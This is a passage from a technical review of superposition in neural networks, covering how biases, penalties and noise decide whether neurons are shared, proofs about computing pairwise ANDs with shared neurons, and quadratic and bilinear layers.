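| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

With squared error, some features had much shorter input directions than others, and the worst one became unrecognisable as soon as two features were active. This is consistent with the network neglecting some of its features. But the measure describes only the worst feature, so it would be the same whether the network neglected one feature or half of them.

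Random weights, the baseline for judging what training adds, already do far better than training with squared error. The fourth-power loss's advantage over them shrinks from 42% with 50 neurons to 18% with 400. This loss helps mainly by keeping the model from neglecting features, and less by improving on a random arrangement.

Borobia and colleagues also trained only the output weights of some networks, leaving the input weights random. With 200 neurons, the limit was 5.87, compared with 8.06 when they trained both. The improvement therefore came from training the input weights, which determine how the features share neurons.

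In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) found a similar code with a third kind of loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The network receives a small set of tokens, each with a random positive strength, and has to assign equal probability to those tokens and none to the rest of a large vocabulary.

The trained network gave each token a sparse, apparently random set of hidden neurons. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that records an item by switching on a few bits and reports an item as present if all its bits are on. A Bloom filter never misses a recorded item, but it sometimes reports an absent one because other items have switched on all its bits. The network made the same kind of mistake on rare inputs, giving a substantial probability to an extra token whose neurons were all already used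 by the correct tokens.

The hidden layer seems mainly to even out the strengths, so that a neuron counts as on or off. ReLU neurons can do this together with a residual connection, because x − ReLU(x − 1) equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The residual connection therefore appears to be a useful part of this network's computation. Gibson considers the explanation incomplete because it doesn't account for how nearly equal the network makes the probabilities.

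Not every trained network uses only a few neurons for each feature. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the logical AND of every pair of sparse inputs and found that it learned dense circuits.

### What would change with GELU

Nobody appears to have repeated the absolute-value or compressed-computation experiments with GELU or another hidden activation function. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) describes a smaller absolute-value model, with 6 features and 6 to 12 hidden neurons, and a version that computes XOR. Both again use ReLU in the hidden layer and at the output. The GELU networks of Scherlis and colleagues had to compute sums of GELUs, so the target changed along with the activation function.

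GELU would probably make less difference here than it does as a readout in the storage model. Two GELU neurons can approximate |x| as GELU(x) + GELU(−x), with a maximum error of 0.34. Multiplying the input weights by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 reduces the maximum error to 0.034. Unlike the storage model, the computation model has output weights that can undo the rescaling, so GELU neurons should be able to use nearly the same codewords as ReLU neurons.

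Training might still not find that solution, because the solution requires large input weights. Weight decay discourages these, and they may grow slowly from a small initialisation. A useful experiment would keep the 100 ReLU targets fixed, change only the hidden activation function, and repeat each run with squared and fourth-power loss.

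## How initialisation, bias and noise decide which neurons are shared

Changing only the exponent of the loss turned dedicated ReLU neurons into shared ones. The outcome can also vary when the loss and activation function stay fixed, because training can settle in different minima. Which minimum it reaches depends on the starting weights, the biases and the learning rate.

### Equal losses with different neurons

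In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger studied networks with more neurons than features. A fixed random matrix P compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the features from them:

x′ = V ReLU(UPx + b)

Training adjusted U, V and b. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so inputs had eight active features on average. The hidden layer usually had 1,024 neurons. Because the output is linear, only the hidden ReLUs can filter out the interference that the compression causes, so this task needs its hidden nonlinearity, unlike the copying task.

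They activated each feature alone with value 1 and called a neuron dedicated if its largest activation was more than 99.9% of the sum of its activations over all features.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one dedicated neuron each, and five had two. The other four had nearly dedicated neurons, with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999.

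Jermyn and colleagues weakly believe that these solutions are separate minima. They would expect the number of dedicated neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off if the solutions were connected by a path of equally good ones. The number did keep rising when they made some features much rarer than others, but they suspect the network was still learning the rare features, which hardly affect the loss.

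### Starting with a negative bias

The dedicated neurons had moderately negative biases, while the shared ones had moderately positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until its input exceeds the usual interference. In one trained network, the dedicated neurons responded only once their feature's value reached about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, there was less interference and the threshold fell to about 0.3. A second dedicated neuron for the same feature let the network reconstruct large values more accurately.

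Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They lowered all the initial biases by 1. The typical input to a neuron at the start was about √p, or 0.125, so no neuron fired and the weights had no gradient. A small weight decay on the biases then moved them slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. The team switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final network would minimise the original loss. This procedure produced many dedicated neurons at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

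With ReLU, the starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −√p. Networks in that range had between 0.6 and 1 dedicated neurons per feature, and higher starting biases gave far fewer. With GELU, the number of dedicated neurons per feature peaked sharply at a starting bias near −1.

The difference arises because ReLU has no fixed scale. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's weights and bias by ten only multiplies its output by ten, whereas GELU's dip stays at an input of about −0.75. If the biases started at −0.3 for both functions, GELU would probably produce fewer dedicated neurons, and much of the gap might disappear if they started at −1. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

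Some neurons remained shared even in the most specialised networks. With 32, 64 and 128 input dimensions, 33, 65 and 130 neurons respectively had positive biases. Together, these neurons computed an almost linear function that added between 0.09 and 0.16 times each feature's value to its output. These slopes match a projection through 64 dimensions, which returns on average 64/512 = 0.125 of each of the 512 features. As in the copying network, the positive biases keep the ReLUs linear. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain this sharing, since the layer has twice as many neurons as features.

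### Sparsity, harder tasks and wider layers

In the storage model, sparser features led to more sharing. Here, the number of dedicated neurons was highest near p = 0.03 and fell as features became more frequent. By p = 0.25, when an average input had 128 active features, there were almost no dedicated neurons left. The compression is fixed in this task, and 64 numbers can't determine the values of 128 active features, so neurons that detect single features no longer work well.

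The number of dedicated neurons also fell when features were very sparse, but for a different reason. The network learned rare features slowly, so the biases had lost most of their negative offset by the time it learned them. Slower weight decay produced more dedicated neurons. A researcher who varied only p could mistake this effect of the training schedule for an effect of sparsity.

Jermyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other targets. The results were similar when the networks had to output a different random compression of the features. When they had to compute absolute values, networks with more dedicated neurons also had lower losses, but a starting bias of −1 was no longer enough. Training also needed a high learning rate or slow bias decay, probably because the harder task takes longer to learn and the biases would otherwise leave the useful range too early.

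Wider layers had more dedicated neurons. The loss fell until there were about as many neurons as features and then levelled off, while the number of dedicated neurons kept rising. The effect of the negative starting bias on the loss also depended on width:

| Neurons (for 512 features) | Loss with a negative starting bias, compared with a zero average bias |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
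| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Jermyn and colleagues conclude that dedicated neurons need not increase the loss even when there are fewer neurons than features, though in their results at 256 and 384 neurons they seem to increase it slightly. They interpret sharing, again tentatively, as a way of compensating for too few neurons.

Extra neurons also require more computation. Going from 512 to 1,024 neurons doubles the number of weights, from about 295,000 to 590,000. To reduce the computation, Jermyn and colleagues removed a random set of connections before training. Removing even a modest share raised the loss so much that a smaller dense network did better for the same amount of computation.

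### Shared neurons by accident

A layer can end up with shared neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They demonstrated it in a storage model with n features, m ≥ n hidden dimensions, a ReLU readout and no biases. Each input had exactly one active feature, with value 1.

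They also added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The loss is

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The preliminary report of this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how two features come to share a neuron:

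1. Initially, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. By chance, one of these weights is the largest in absolute value.
2. Reducing the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate. Ignoring a constant factor, weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. If λ is 0.001, this threshold is 0.01 when the squared length is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.99. The rising threshold eliminates one weight after another until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.
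3. Sometimes the same neuron wins for two features. If their weights have the same sign, the dot product of the two directions is positive. The ReLU lets this interference through, and training shrinks both weights until at least one feature loses its place on the neuron.
4. If the weights have opposite signs, the dot product is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The interference doesn't add to the loss, so training has no reason to separate the features.

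The result is an antipodal pair, but sharing a neuron has no benefit here because other neurons are free. Two dedicated neurons would give exactly the same loss, including the penalty.

The expected number of such pairs follows from the random start. Two given features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m, and their weights have opposite signs half the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number is

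n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this formula gives about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons, 16 in a layer of 1,024, and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons, and the number of shared neurons followed the formula fairly closely.

The estimate is roughest for the narrowest layer, where several features often start with the same winning neuron. Counting the neurons that initially win at least one feature of each sign gives about 40 instead of 64, though features that lose their first neuron may later form pairs on other neurons.

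Avoiding these accidents by adding neurons requires far more neurons than features. For 256 features, the formula still predicts one shared neuron in a layer of about 16,000. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, by contrast, somewhat more neurons than features were enough to give every feature its own neuron.

*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a remedy that needs less computation. We could duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. The copies might then specialise in different features. The paper does not test this experimentally.

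### Which parts of the explanation depend on the activation function

The accident requires a readout that suppresses negative interference. With a linear readout, training would separate the two features whatever their signs.

This kind of accidental sharing also requires a hidden layer that passes negative values, because a ReLU on the hidden neurons would erase the feature with the negative weight. The formula n²/(4m) therefore doesn't predict how many ReLU neurons in a language model are shared by accident. Other kinds of accidental sharing might still occur there. For example, two features that never appear in the same context could share a neuron if later layers used the context to tell them apart.

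The training data matters too. A commenter on the preliminary report objected that no two features were ever active together. Antipodal pairs cause errors only when both features are active, and the commenter expected much less sharing if that sometimes happened. The researchers agreed that the frequency of joint activation should be varied, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data. How much sharing would remain is unknown and probably depends on how strong the penalty is compared with the error from joint activations.

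### L1 penalties and noise

An L1 penalty seems to have opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. Jermyn and colleagues used one to produce dedicated neurons, and it worked about as well as a negative starting bias. Lecomte and colleagues used one in a model that ended up with shared neurons.

Comparing what each network would do without the penalty resolves the contradiction. The storage model's hidden layer has no privileged basis, so without a penalty every neuron would respond to many features. The penalty creates a privileged basis and moves each feature onto one neuron, which leaves most neurons with at most one feature and some with two. This greatly reduces mixing, but the penalty also makes the remaining accidental sharing permanent.

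In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the hidden ReLU already provides a privileged basis, and the penalty favours solutions with fewer active neurons. A penalty that is too strong increases the reconstruction error, and one that is too weak leaves more neurons shared. A negative starting bias doesn't change the loss, but it works only if the biases decay slowly enough.

Noise can play a similar role. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that training networks to handle random noise adds three implicit terms to the loss. These terms make neurons fire rarely and specialise in features with high variance. But a neuron that fires rarely isn't necessarily dedicated to one feature, because it could respond to two rare ones.

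Shi and colleagues report that noise, like an L1 penalty, can preserve accidental sharing. In the storage model, whether noise favours the neuron axes depends on its distribution. If we add independent, normally distributed noise with equal variance to each hidden neuron, the noise has the same distribution in every direction, so it can't create a privileged basis.

Noise that is always +σ or −σ on each neuron can favour aligning each feature with one neuron, which makes collisions possible. If a feature's direction has length 1 and lies along one neuron, the noise in its readout is never larger than σ. If the direction is spread evenly over 100 neurons, the noise has the same standard deviation but is approximately normal, and it exceeds 2σ on about 2% of inputs. When the feature is absent and interference puts its readout at −2σ, the ReLU therefore removes all the noise in the aligned case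 but lets some through in the spread case.

### Comparing activation functions fairly

Giving every activation function the same starting point doesn't make a comparison fair, as the disagreements about sigmoid readouts suggested. The comparison also needs enough runs. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, the collision formula predicts about four shared neurons per run. If collisions are roughly independent, the standard deviation between runs is about two. If another activation function reduced the average from four to three, we would need nearly 30 runs of each function for that difference to be twice its standard error.

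The effect of the activation function can be hard to separate from the effects of the weight penalty and the noise, as an informal experiment with 8 features and 12 hidden dimensions shows. The experimenter used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract feature directions from the hidden layer, then measured how strongly they overlapped. Replacing ReLU and an L1 penalty on the weights with GELU and an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared weights, reduced the overlap score by 18%. The experimenter credited the L2 penalty. But in a comparison that kept ReLU and used a different kind of noise, changing the penalty reduced the score by only 8%. No two of the eight settings differed only in the activation function, so GELU's contribution is unknown.

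The same experiment tested orthogonal starting weights, which reduce the initial overlap between features. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, they lowered the score by 7%. Each setting had ten runs, but this difference is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Some properties vary much less between runs. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyses large ReLU storage models whose features are statistically interchangeable. These models reliably learn the same algorithm, and their performance depends on the weights only through large-scale statistics. A few runs may therefore be enough to compare the losses of such models. We can't learn from those runs how often individual neurons are shared, because the loss doesn't depend on how the feature directions line up with the neurons.

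Training time is another possible confounder. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Chen and colleagues in which superposition creates a bottleneck that makes learning follow a power law in training time. Dedicated neurons for rare features can keep appearing long after the loss levels off, so training until it does isn't always enough.

A fairer comparison would tune the starting bias, weight scale and learning rate separately for each activation function, then report the range of neuron sharing among runs with nearly equal loss. If the ranges for ReLU and GELU overlapped widely, changing the starting bias would be a simpler way to get dedicated neurons than changing the activation function.

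## What theory proves about computing with shared neurons

Experimental results depend on the initialisation, learning rate and loss. Proofs about what any choice of weights could achieve avoid this dependence. Most proofs about networks that compute with shared neurons concern one task, computing the logical AND of pairs of features.

### The AND of every pair

Suppose there are n features, each 0 or 1, with at most s active on any input. A hidden layer of m neurons, with activations h, has to make the AND of every pair linearly readable. That is, each pair must have a readout vector r such that r·h, plus a constant if needed, is within ε of 1 when both features are active and within ε of 0 otherwise.

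The task needs a nonlinear hidden layer only if ε is below 1/4. The linear readout (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4 returns −1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 when zero, one and two features are active, so its error is at most 1/4, which is the lowest maximum error any linear readout can achieve.

A single ReLU neuron computes one AND exactly, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both features are 1. Dedicating a neuron to each pair takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

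### Averaging over shared ReLU neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer neurons are enough. In its construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two of those features are active. The network reads the AND of two features by averaging the neurons connected to both.

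For example, suppose four neurons are connected to both A and B, and each is also connected to one other feature: C, D, E or F.

| Active features | Outputs of the four neurons | Average | Correct value of A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C, D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The first neuron by itself can't distinguish A AND B from A AND C. Averaging works because the signal appears in all four neurons, while the interference from C appears only in the first. That first neuron can also help to read A AND C and B AND C.

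Suppose a layer has m neurons, and each is connected to any given feature with probability q. About mq² neurons are connected to both A and B, and a fraction q of those are also connected to C. With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and q = 0.1, about 100 neurons are connected to both features in each pair, and C adds about 0.1 to the readout for A and B when it is active together with A. Giving each pair its own neuron would take about 50 times as many neurons. The errors vary, and a few of the half a billion combinations of a pair and a third feature have errors of about 0.3.

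Hänni and colleagues set q to log²n/√m. The error is then at most of order s²q if one feature of the pair is active, and s³q² if neither is. For a fixed s, a width proportional to log⁸n/ε² therefore suffices, which grows more slowly than any power of n.

This result describes very large n. If the unspecified constant is 1 and ε is 0.1, log⁸n/ε² is about 500 million neurons for 1,000 features, roughly a thousand times as many as using one neuron per pair. The formula falls below one neuron per pair only at around 400,000 features. The example with 10,000 neurons shows that the construction can save neurons with far fewer features if we accept larger errors.

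### Inputs that are already in superposition

In a deep network, the features reaching a layer are usually compressed too, so reading each one produces false signals before the layer has computed anything.

If n features have random directions in m dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. A neuron connected to qn features adds up that many false signals of random sign, totaling about √(qn/m). This total must stay well below 1, or the neuron will fire when it shouldn't. Since q is roughly 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, n can't be much larger than m^(3/2), so m must be at least about n^(2/3).

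This agrees with the width that Hänni and colleagues give in their summary. They write m for the number of features and state the width as Õ(m^(2/3)), where Õ hides constants and powers of logarithms. With n features and m neurons, it becomes m = Õ(n^(2/3)). Their individual theorems give different widths for different conditions:

| Task | Sufficient width | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, with each input feature on its own axis | Õ(1/ε²) | All inputs with at most s active features, for fixed s |
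| All pairs, with compressed inputs | Õ(√n/ε²) | All inputs with at most s active features, for fixed s |
| A deep logical circuit with n features per layer | Õ(n^(2/3)s²) | All but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which every layer has at most s active features |

The noise estimate above doesn't explain the smaller width in the second row. All the widths in the table are sufficient, so a smaller one doesn't contradict a larger one.

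A deep circuit also has to stop errors from growing from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that round values, using the function

3·ReLU(z − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(z − 2/3)

This function is 0 for z below 1/3 and 1 for z above 2/3, so it removes errors smaller than 1/3. A single ReLU is flat only on one side, which is enough for the storage model. Here, active features also need correcting, so the second ReLU provides a flat region around 1.

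### A random layer already contains the ANDs

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough ReLU layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases makes the AND of every pair readable. To read A AND B, they give a positive readout weight to neurons where A and B have weights of the same sign, and a negative weight of the same size to the rest.

If only A is active and the weights have variance 1, both groups of neurons have an average output of 0.40, and their contributions cancel. If A and B are both active, they reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the averages are 0.80 and 0.33. The difference signals the AND.

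Hänni and colleagues say the same strategy works for any reasonable nonlinear activation function, although they prove it only for ReLU. "Reasonable" has to exclude some familiar cases, such as tanh without biases. Flipping the sign of all of a tanh neuron's weights leaves it in the same group but flips the sign of its output, so both groups average zero for every input. A fixed nonzero bias would break this symmetry.

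The theorem implies that a linear probe could read "A and B" even from a random layer. Reading it from a trained layer therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute that property or that later layers use it.

### A lower bound for every activation function

These constructions show that certain widths are sufficient. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of bits needed to specify a network's parameters. The bound applies to a single architecture that can compute any ordered list of N pairwise ANDs if its parameters are set appropriately. For almost every list, the parameters need Ω(N log N) bits, meaning at least a constant times N log N for large N.

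The argument is based on counting the functions that the architecture has to distinguish. Suppose Alice and Bob have numbered all the possible lists of ANDs. To send a message, Alice picks the list that matches it and sends Bob the parameters that make the network compute that list. Bob runs the network on all the relevant inputs, works out which list it computes, and looks up the message. If there are F lists, this transmits log₂F bits. The parameters must therefore contain at least that many bits for almost every list, because otherwise Alice could compress arbitrary messages.

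Rearranging N fixed ANDs already gives N! different lists, so specifying one list takes at least log₂(N!) bits, which grows like N log₂N. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. A network consisting of one square matrix would need at least about 1,520 rows and columns to hold that many bits at 8 bits per weight, or about 1,075 at 16 bits per weight.

Adler and Shavit extend the result to networks that make mistakes on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half. They restrict the messages to lists whose outputs differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of inputs, so Bob can still identify the right list by finding the closest match, as with an error-correcting code. They also choose test inputs that each activate one of the ANDs in question, because a network that always outputs zero could be right almost all the time on arbitrary inputs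 with two active features.

If the network uses square m × m matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight, the result implies that

m = Ω(√(N log N))

Equivalently, m neurons can compute at most O(m²/log m) of these outputs. By contrast, a layer that only has to store features can hold a number of them exponential in its width.

The proof doesn't use any property of the activation function. Alice and Bob could exchange the parameters of a ReLU, GELU or quadratic network, or of a program that isn't a neural network. A different activation function may allow a simpler construction or a better constant, but it can't beat the bound.

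The bound also applies only to an architecture that can compute a whole family of functions. It doesn't limit how compactly a network could compute one particular function, so Shi and colleagues state the gap between storing and computing only for specified families of tasks. If the network may return the ANDs in any order, the proven minimum falls to Ω(N log(n(n − 1)/2N)) bits if it must make no errors. If the network may err on a small fraction of inputs and has to compute at most half of all possible pairs, the minimum is Ω(N).

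The bound is consistent with the result that a width of Õ(1/ε²) makes all n(n − 1)/2 ANDs readable, because that width doesn't include the readout vectors, one for each pair. N readout vectors of length m contain N·m numbers, so they can hold N log N bits even if m is only about log N. A further layer of limited width that uses the ANDs can select only as many as its weights can specify.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a ReLU network that computes any list of N ANDs without error, using O(√N log N) neurons. This is within a factor of √(log N) of the minimum, so a better activation function could reduce the number of neurons only slightly. They conclude that quadratic activations "cannot yield much benefit" for these problems.

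In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each input feature has its own random set of neurons, and the neurons shared by two sets compute the AND of those two features. Adler and Shavit instead give each output a random set of neurons and connect both of its inputs to that set. This works well when each input appears in few ANDs. Inputs that appear in more than N^(1/4) ANDs would cause too much interference, so Adler and Shavit handle them separately, using a method closer to that of Hänni and colleagues.

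For a million ANDs, √N log N is about 14,000 and N^(2/3) is 10,000, so the slower growth of √N log N doesn't guarantee a smaller network at realistic sizes. The main construction also assumes that at most two features are active at once. Allowing v active features multiplies the width by a factor on the order of v·2^v·log n.

### What quadratic neurons change

A quadratic neuron produces products directly. If it has weights wᵢ, its output is

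(w·x)² = Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼxᵢxⱼ

For features that are 0 or 1, xᵢxⱼ is the AND of features i and j, so every neuron contains the AND of every pair of features connected to it. These cross terms are the desired outputs here, but they were errors in the quadratic capacity model because its target contained only squares.

Setting each weight to +1 or −1 at random makes it possible to separate the pairs. Multiplying each neuron's output by w_A·w_B, averaging over the neurons and halving the result gives x_A·x_B on average. The other terms have random signs, so they tend to cancel.

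The table compares three layers of 10,000 neurons. The first uses random subsets with q = 0.1, and the other two use random signs without biases. All values are readouts of A AND B, scaled so that the average is 1 when only A and B are active. The number after ± is the standard deviation over random choices of the weights.

| Active features | ReLU, random subsets | ReLU, random signs | Quadratic, random signs |
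|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 ± 0.01 | 0 ± 0.005 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 ± 0.02 | 1 ± 0.01 |
| A, C | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0 ± 0.02 | 0 ± 0.01 |
| A, B, C | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 1 ± 0.02 |

With random signs, ReLU and quadratic neurons have random errors of similar size, which shrink like 1/√m. The main difference is in the last row, where adding C to A and B halves the ReLU signal but leaves the quadratic signal at 1. A ReLU readout of this kind therefore requires a rough count of the active features. Hänni and colleagues handle this by assuming that all inputs have about the same length, or by adding two layers that make their lengths equal.

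The advantage of quadratic neurons seems much larger when the input features are compressed. An informal write-up that preceded the paper by Hänni and colleagues places the features in r dimensions and uses m = r² quadratic neurons, enough to compute every product of two coordinates. If f_A and f_B are the directions of two features and v is the compressed input, a linear readout can then compute (f_A·v)(f_B·v). Suppose all directions have length 1 and overlap by δ. The readout is (1 + δ)² when A and B are active, and 2δ(1 + δ) when A and C are active. The errors are small if δ is small, and exponentially many directions with small overlaps fit in r dimensions. The number of features whose ANDs can be read out is therefore exponential in √m. The write-up's result for ReLU neurons covers only about m^(3/2) features.

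The write-up does not settle whether this reflects a real advantage of quadratic neurons. The later theorem on random ReLU layers narrows the gap by allowing the number of features to be any fixed power of m. In both cases, Adler and Shavit's bound still limits how many of the readable ANDs a next layer of similar width can be set to use.

Other smooth functions can approximate the square. For small z, GELU(z) + GELU(−z) is about 0.8z², so a pair of GELU neurons with small input weights and large output weights behaves much like one quadratic neuron. The same construction works for any smooth function near a point where it curves. Tanh doesn't curve at zero, so it needs a bias. But large output weights also amplify any noise in the hidden neurons.

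ReLU is better than a quadratic activation for computing ANDs of more than two features. Changing the bias from −1 to −2 makes a ReLU neuron respond to three active features instead of two, and Hänni and colleagues use this to compute three-way ANDs in one layer. A quadratic layer contains only products of two features, so any linear readout of a three-way AND must be wrong by at least 1/8 on some input. Forming triple products takes a second quadratic layer.

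Quadratic neurons also need two layers to round a value to 0 or 1. Squaring once reduces an error near 0, turning 0.1 into 0.01, but increases an error above 1, turning 1.1 into 1.21. Two layers can compute 1 − (1 − z²)², which maps 0.1 to 0.02 and both 0.9 and 1.1 to 0.96, reducing errors near both 0 and 1.

### How wide a linear readout must be

A later layer reads its inputs linearly before applying its activation function. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for this linear readout to recover the features accurately. They consider n features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them nonzero. One matrix maps the features into m dimensions, and another reads them back. Every readout must be within ε of the correct value for every such input.

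A width of O(k² log n) is provably sufficient and Ω((k²/log k)·log(n/k)) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε. A nonlinear decoder needs only O(k log(n/k)) dimensions. The number of features, n, can therefore still be exponential in the width, but the number active together, k, is much more restricted.

The k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all k active features has the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each overlap has to be below about ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions meet this condition once m is around 4(k/ε)² ln n. For n = 1,000,000 features, k = 10 and ε = 0.5, m is about 22,000. With k = 20, it is about 88,000.

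Garg and colleagues multiply the two matrices to show that no choice of directions avoids this. The product has rank at most m, and its diagonal must be close to 1. Such a matrix is known to have large off-diagonal entries if its rank is too low. Applying this to every large group of features shows that interfering pairs are common, so some readout must receive substantial interference from at least 2k features. The interference from at least k of these has the same sign, and activating those features together pushes the error above ε.

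Earlier calculations showed that a linear readout gains nothing from superposition when features are independent. Those calculations used squared error summed over all features, while Garg and colleagues limit the error of each feature separately. If a million features share 22,000 dimensions and ten are active with value 1, the readout for each absent feature is typically off by only about 0.02. But the squared errors over all the absent features add up to about 450, compared with 10 for a model that always outputs zero.

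Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each readout doesn't significantly increase the number of features. A ReLU readout made a large difference in the storage model because that model was trained to minimise the average loss on sparse inputs. But a guarantee for every input must also hold for the rare ones in which many interfering features are active together.

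The requirement is much weaker if the readout only has to work on most inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes a set of k active features, chooses the directions at random, and asks how likely any readout is to be wrong by more than ε. The false signals now have random signs, so their sum grows like √k instead of k. Without noise, a width of

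m = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps the probability of failure below δ. For the same million features, with ten active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,530 dimensions instead of 22,000. A layer of that width can still fail on unfavourable combinations. Vompa's simulations, with 64 to 512 dimensions and up to 4,096 features, support a Gaussian estimate of the failure rate in the range where failures are rare.

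### Whether training finds these solutions

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Adler and Shavit's lower bound concerns the range of functions an architecture can compute before training fixes its weights, so it doesn't limit a single trained network. Garg and colleagues' lower bound covers any layer that stores its features linearly, trained or not, but only if the linear readout has to work on every input with at most k active features.

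The theorem about random layers comes closest to a statement about training, because if the hidden layer stays fixed, finding the best readout under squared error is ordinary linear regression, which has no bad local minima. The informal write-up describes an experiment that tried a version of this with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The whole network was first trained to compute ANDs, then the hidden layer was replaced with a random one and only the readouts were trained. The errors were about as small as before. The write-up calls this weak evidence, because it was unclear how small an error should count as success.

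They also found that the loss mattered, because a network can achieve a low squared error by always outputting zero. If three of 100 features are active, only three of the 4,950 ANDs are 1. They therefore gave extra weight to the outputs that should be 1 and used higher powers of the error, which are closer to the worst-case error in the theorems. Toy networks have since learned codes like Adler and Shavit's, and the 100-ReLU network trained on fourth-power loss used similar sets of neurons.

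All the results on ANDs assume that features are either on or off and are rarely active together. Hänni and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, since real networks may also use continuous or dense features.

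## Bilinear and gated layers in place of elementwise activations

A quadratic neuron multiplies a weighted sum of its inputs by itself. A bilinear layer multiplies two different weighted sums:

g(x) = (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden neuron computes one number with W₁ and another with W₂, and outputs their product. This multiplication is the layer's only nonlinearity. A third matrix usually maps the products to the layer's output.

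*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed replacing ReLU and GELU layers with bilinear layers because linear algebra can describe bilinear layers exactly. It aimed to make a layer's computation readable, which is a different goal from reducing the number of shared neurons.

### A layer as a table of products

Let w and v be the rows of W₁ and W₂ that belong to one neuron. The neuron's output is

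(w·x)(v·x) = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼvₖxⱼxₖ = xᵀBx, with B = wvᵀ

The expression xᵀBx is a quadratic form, in which the entry Bⱼₖ is the weight that the neuron gives to the product xⱼxₖ. Stacking the matrices of all the neurons gives a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, that specifies the whole layer.

Since xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are the same number, only the sum of Bⱼₖ and Bₖⱼ affects the output. We can therefore replace B with the average of B and its transpose. This matrix is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors.

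The simplest example is a neuron that multiplies two inputs, x and y. Its symmetric matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places. One eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/2, and the other is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1/2. Each contributes its eigenvalue times the squared projection of the input onto it, so

xy = ½((x + y)/√2)² − ½((x − y)/√2)² = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

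The small ReLU network in the introduction could only approximate these two squares, whereas one bilinear neuron computes the product exactly.

Every bilinear neuron is a difference of two squares like this one, unless w and v are parallel, in which case a single square is enough. Therefore, 2m quadratic neurons with suitable output weights can do anything that a bilinear layer with m neurons can. Like quadratic neurons, the bilinear layer can compute the ANDs of many pairs.

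### Why elementwise functions have no such table

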